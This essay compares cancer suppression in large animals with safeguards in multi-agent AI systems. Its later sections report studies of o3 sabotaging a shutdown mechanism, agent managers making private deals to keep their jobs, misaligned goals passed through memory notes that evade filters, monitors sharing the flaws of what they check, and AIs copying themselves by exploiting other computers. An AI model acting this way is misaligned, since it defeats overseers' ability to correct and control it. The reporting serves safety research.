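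Large animals must therefore have better protection per cell. Part of this protection is preventing mutations. According to *From mice to humans*, long-lived mammals accumulate far fewer mutations per year in the gut lining, so species reach the end of life with similar totals. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites a threefold range in mutation burden across mammals whose body masses vary 40,000-fold.

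Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly had fewer malignant tumors than others of the same size. They estimate that this history reduces malignancy in Asian elephants by 56 percent, to the level they would expect in a tiger, which is a tenth of the size. Compton and colleagues object in their letter that the measure of size change treats shrinking and growing alike. A small species might have inherited strong defenses from a large ancestor. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* applies this idea to birds.

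### The elephant's extra p53 genes

Better defenses against cancer in large animals are good evidence of selection on organisms, but the selection need not have been against cancer. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that resistance to cancer is a by-product of selection for keeping the body in working order. Most genes that suppress tumors have other functions. *TP53* helps mouse embryos develop and flatworms heal, and relatives of *Rb* regulate development in plants. A large animal also needs more cell divisions to grow up, so it would benefit from fewer mutations long before the age when most cancers appear.

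This is plausible but difficult to test, because the same gene can protect an embryo early in life and prevent tumors later. The elephant has become the main test case. Humans have one *TP53* gene, in the usual two copies. Elephants have about 20 *TP53* genes, and all but one are retrogenes, which form when a cell copies a gene's RNA back into DNA and inserts that DNA into the genome.

*TP53 copy number expansion* argues that these genes evolved as a defense against cancer. The copies multiplied as the elephant's ancestors grew large, and elephant cells are unusually quick to self-destruct after DNA damage. Several of the retrogenes are active and contribute to this sensitivity, although they don't seem to switch on other genes as normal p53 does. The 2023 study found that one of them, retrogene 9, can trigger apoptosis by acting at the mitochondria.

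Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, argues that elephants' extra copies of TP53 could have spread by chance. The protein encoded by the original retrogene had already shrunk from 390 amino acids to 157 before the retrogene multiplied. Of the 19 copies in African elephants, 14 now encode 88 amino acids or fewer. Nunney found no compelling sign of selection on that stretch, and the number of copies fits a model in which a new duplicate arises about once per million generations and spreads by chance.

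*Uncoupling elephant TP53 and cancer* (2023) suggests a third explanation. Elephants' testes stay inside the body, where heat could damage the DNA of developing sperm, and extra p53 might protect it. In Scientific American, Vincent Lynch says that the extra TP53 copies could have evolved to protect sperm DNA, to prevent cancer, or both. Hyraxes, small relatives of elephants, complicate the sperm explanation because they also have internal testes but far fewer than 20 copies.

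Tumor records don't establish whether elephants get unusually little cancer. The 2023 study cites a survey that found no malignant tumors in 35 African elephants. But even if 8 percent of African elephants died with a malignant tumor, about one in twenty samples of that size would contain none. For Asian elephants, *Paradoxical indeed* cites malignancy rates from 0.4 to 14.6 percent. Butler and colleagues found the species' rate lower than expected for its size but not exceptionally low.

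Laboratory evidence that some retrogenes now help damaged elephant cells die is stronger than the evidence that they spread because natural selection favored protection against cancer. The retrogenes are probably only part of the elephant's protection. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* reports that elephant cells are also good at halting division while they repair their DNA. *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians* found extra copies of other tumor-suppressing genes throughout the group of mammals that includes elephants, and suggests that many mechanisms with small effects add up.

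Not all giant animals rely on cells that self-destruct more readily. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses evidence that bowhead whales owe much of their cancer resistance to unusually good DNA repair. When Compton, Harris and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to radiation and a DNA-damaging drug, the cells' response did not significantly predict how often each species got tumors. Mutation rates did, though only nine species had the necessary data.

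## What carries over to AI systems made of many parts

Animals keep their cells working together by starting from one cell, by restraining mutants as they arise, and often by setting aside a germline. Some AI systems also consist of many parts that can work against one another, such as groups of language-model agents. A language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. An agent is a running copy of the model that uses tools, such as a file system or a web browser, to carry out a task. A company can start hundreds of agents from one stored set of weights, much as one fertilized egg gives rise to many cells.

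### Parts that work against the whole

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term "subsystem alignment" for keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes. In their simplest example, one part of an agent forms beliefs, and another part acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the belief-forming part than to do its job. They advise against designs in which an agent has to outsmart its own parts, unless there is a strong reason to think it always can.

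The parts of a system can come into conflict when a designer divides a task among them. A house-building system might have a part that builds stairs. If building stairs is that part's only goal, it may build them where no house needs them. But giving it the whole goal would amount to putting a second house-building system inside the first. The part therefore works toward a simpler substitute for the whole goal, which may reward it for convincing the rest of the system that it has done the work.

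Parts with goals of their own can also arise without a designer intending them. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. A program that scores well may be pursuing a goal that matched the designer's only during training. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced animals that want many other things. Cancer arises differently, because a tumor cell spreads by multiplying faster than its neighbors, while training keeps a misaligned program because it did well on the designer's test.

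It is also unclear when a group of agents counts as a single agent. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, suggests that it does when attributing beliefs and goals to the group helps predict its behavior, as with a corporation. He argues that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory that describes a group and its members in the same terms. One reply sketches a very simple version of such a theory, which attributes a goal to a system only if some set of beliefs and preferences would make its choice the single best one. In the reply's example, two agents who each toss a fair coin pass this test separately but fail it as a pair, so by this test a group can lack a goal even when each member has one.

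Groups can fail even when every member works as intended, which is one reason Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) devote a separate report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, to the subject. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites a list by the AI company Anthropic that divides such failures into problems of coordination, conformity, knowledge and incompatible goals. Of these, only incompatible goals resemble the conflict between a tumor and a body.

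Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, extend the theory of transitions to humans and AI together, arguing that the two could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds that humans might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. He uses transmissible cancers as evidence that a lineage can arise inside an individual and then evolve separately. But he says present language models persist and change without reproducing, whereas the body's safeguards evolved among cells and organisms that do reproduce.

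### One set of weights

Starting every agent from the same stored weights resembles the single-cell bottleneck, because the agents begin identical and restarting them discards whatever went wrong in the previous group. This comparison is an inference from the biology, and neither Rainey nor Demski and Garrabrant make it.

Restarting agents from the same weights is less like a bottleneck than it looks. A bottleneck exposes mutants to selection between bodies, but restarting, like restoring a computer from a backup, creates no differences between groups for selection to act on.

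A flaw in the weights comes back with every restart. Selection between people keeps seriously harmful inherited mutations rare, but selection between groups of agents cannot remove a flaw that every group has.

Shared weights also need not produce shared goals. Shared genes align a body's cells because selection favors genes that leave more copies, but ordinary training doesn't reward weights for being copied. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a model's goals might be indexical, referring to whichever copy has them. For example, two copies that each aim to "finish my task first" may compete for the same computer, even though their goals are worded identically.

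*How to Count AIs* also cites evidence that some models care about their copies. In initial tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. This is weak evidence of concern for copies, since a model might also disable a shutdown to finish its task.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether copies cooperate. Five agents running the same model played a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally.

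An agent that contributes one token gets 0.32 back and so loses 0.68, while the other four together gain 1.28. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favor contributing whenever relatedness exceeded 0.53, so a clone of cells facing these payoffs should evolve to contribute everything. The language models did not, at least when they had no way to communicate:

| Model | How often agents contributed anything | Average contribution (out of 20) |
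|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

These are older models, and the results were unstable. When another experiment repeated the same condition, Gemini agents contributed only 55.5 percent of the time. The agents also saw only anonymous labels, so they couldn't know they were playing against copies of themselves. But cells in a body don't need to know that their neighbors are clones, because selection has already built cooperation into them. Talking did help the language models, and Claude agents contributed all 20 tokens once they could send public messages.

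Recognizing kin protects cooperation in the fungus *Neurospora*, but telling AI agents about their kinship can weaken it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents had to agree on a leader or on a member to remove. When they learned which model family each of them belonged to, they split into camps by family, although they all had the same objective and no reward for forming groups.

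### Stored weights and running agents

Preventing running agents from changing the stored weights resembles germline sequestration. If an agent goes wrong during a job, later agents still start from the original weights, just as a mutation in the liver can't reach an animal's eggs. This comparison is also an inference.

As in animals, protecting the stored copy does not protect the running system. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes agents whose behavior gets worse over long interactions even though their weights never change. It attributes the decline to the text agents accumulate as they work, including shared memory, because each new output depends on earlier ones.

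Other agents can also be the cause. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned agents opposing opinions on a contested policy issue. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent kept to its side for 20 rounds. When agents discussed the issue, those running GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those running Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, and those running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their camps.

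"Alignment" in this experiment means holding an assigned opinion, and an agent that changes its opinion during a discussion has not necessarily malfunctioned. The change also doesn't produce more copies of the agent, so the agent is a poor match for a defecting cell. It more closely resembles the genetically normal pigment cells in Levin's tadpoles, which began to invade other tissues because of signals from elsewhere in the body.

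Developers also deliberately open the barrier around the weights by repeatedly retraining their models, partly on information from earlier use. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. A germline set aside early in development prevents the soma from passing on acquired changes, whether helpful or harmful. Developers want to keep the helpful ones, so they have to decide which changes to let through.

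### A hundred copies with one memory

Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes that later agents read. Suppose a hundred copies of a model share one memory and work on one job after another. On each job, each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a harmful note, such as advice to skip a safety check. Each job then has about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one harmful note.

If the operator wipes the memory after each job, a harmful note affects only the job that produced it. If the memory carries forward and nobody removes anything, the chance that it contains a harmful note by the end of job *n* is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The operator could also keep the memory but check it after every job. In the table, each check catches half of the harmful notes, in one of two ways:

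| Treatment of the memory | Chance of a harmful note in the hundredth job | Jobs affected out of the first 100, on average |
|---|---|---|
| wiped after each job | 1% | 1 |
| carried forward without checks | 63% | 37 |
| carried forward, with an independent 50% chance of catching each note at every check | 2% | 2 |
| carried forward, with checks that always miss the same half | 40% | 22 |

Repeated checks work almost as well as wiping if a note that slips past one check may fail the next, but much less well if some notes always look harmless. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this can happen. In its experiments, an automatic filter for toxic language rated all the memory summaries as clean. But agents that read summaries of toxic conversations had an average toxicity score of 0.141, compared with 0.001 for those that read summaries of neutral ones.

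In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's goals can reach another through memory. Current models don't generally pursue the harmful goals they were studying, so the researchers gave the first agent instructions that made it misaligned. It could not carry out its goal in that session, but it could leave notes. A second agent, with neutral instructions and an unrelated task, then read the notes and had a chance to act on them. The team ran 20 such scenarios with 11 models.

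The second agent carried out the harmful goal in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated that goal, and in 18 percent when they described only the first agent's values. Notes could still have an effect after 100 unrelated sessions, and weaker models could pass goals to more capable ones. A harmful note can therefore outlast the model that wrote it, much as the dog tumor has outlived the dog in which it arose. But a note can last without multiplying, so it lacks the replication advantage that makes a tumor grow.

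Das and colleagues also tested two defenses on the same scenarios and models. Without any defense, the goal passed to the second agent in 71 percent of runs. Having another language model check the notes reduced this to 34 percent, and removing the memory tool reduced it to 11 percent. In the remaining cases, the agents wrote their goals in ordinary files instead. Wiping a memory thus protects later agents only if goals can't reach them another way, just as the fungal colonies lost the benefit of starting from single spores once they could fuse.

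The experiment shows that a stored goal can influence a normal agent. It doesn't show how often agents would form such goals on their own, a rate the example sets at one in 10,000. Wiping the memory also discards useful notes, so it may not be worth doing where harmful notes are very rare or easy to recognize. If the tendency to skip safety checks is in the weights, wiping makes no difference, because all hundred copies start every job with it.

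### Agents that monitor one another

Rainey expects that if AI systems ever form lineages that reproduce independently, their interests will diverge from those of humans, and partnerships between the two will need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. Applying this idea to agents that monitor one another within a single AI system goes beyond his argument.

Seyedin and colleagues tested such policing by giving one agent in each group the power to reward and punish the others. Contributions rose, but most of the improvement seems to come from communication, because the groups with managers could also exchange messages. They report that with neither messages nor a manager, the share of agents contributing was 16 percent for Grok and 0 for Qwen. With messages alone, Grok agents contributed about 95 percent of the time and Qwen agents 62 percent. With both, the share contributing was 100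 percent for Grok and between 56 and 76 percent for Qwen.

A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed five different models and could always communicate. With an elected manager, these groups contributed 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen, but only half a point lower in the mix that did not. Enforcement does seem to help when some members of a group are inclined to defect.

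Peers could sometimes sustain cooperation without a manager. A group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5 percent of the time. Defecting slime mold cells can ruin a mixed group because they multiply, but a Qwen agent that keeps its tokens is still only one agent in the next round. The agent can also change its behavior in response to the others, which a mutant that has lost a gene cannot easily do.

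The agents in charge were not always trustworthy. When the manager's job came with a salary, every model except GPT-4o made private deals to win or keep the job. Groups of identical models never voted out a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups voted one out in only 8.3 percent of theirs.

Identical copies have a further weakness as monitors. Immune cells can detect some tumor cells because they look different from healthy ones, but a monitor with the same weights as the system it checks also has any flaw in those weights, and may fail to detect it. A monitor based on a different model is more likely to detect the flaw, though it may have flaws or goals of its own.

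### Selection between whole systems

Unlike animals, most groups of AI agents leave no offspring, so their defenses against misbehaving members improve only if people improve them. One advantage is that a developer can fix a flaw after seeing it once, without waiting for many systems to fail.

Rainey describes one way selection between whole systems could begin. Businesses compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, people could copy that system into new companies, which would then resemble the old one. Competition could favor the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful copies.

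Biologists and philosophers disagree about how close AI is to evolving by natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what gets copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. (Szathmáry also co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.) Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the evolutionary methods now used in AI development fit the breeder scenario, because humans set the tests and control reproduction. He compares these methods to domestication.

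Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), answer that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In an extreme example from Demski and Garrabrant, a safe program prints 1 forever and a dangerous one eventually prints 0. To be certain that a program is safe without reading its code, an observer might have to watch it for a time that grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. Ordinary tests can make a failure less likely but cannot rule it out.

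Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For natural selection to occur, the copies would also need to differ in how well they copy themselves and pass those differences on.

Boudry's description of current development is better, but it could become inaccurate if agents began to copy themselves outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a deployed system can evolve. Beyond such a threshold, a group of agents could develop something much closer to cancer than a harmful note is. An agent that copied itself faster than the others could take over the group's computers at the expense of their shared task. Selection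 would favor that agent, and would favor defenses against it only if whole groups also competed and left copies.
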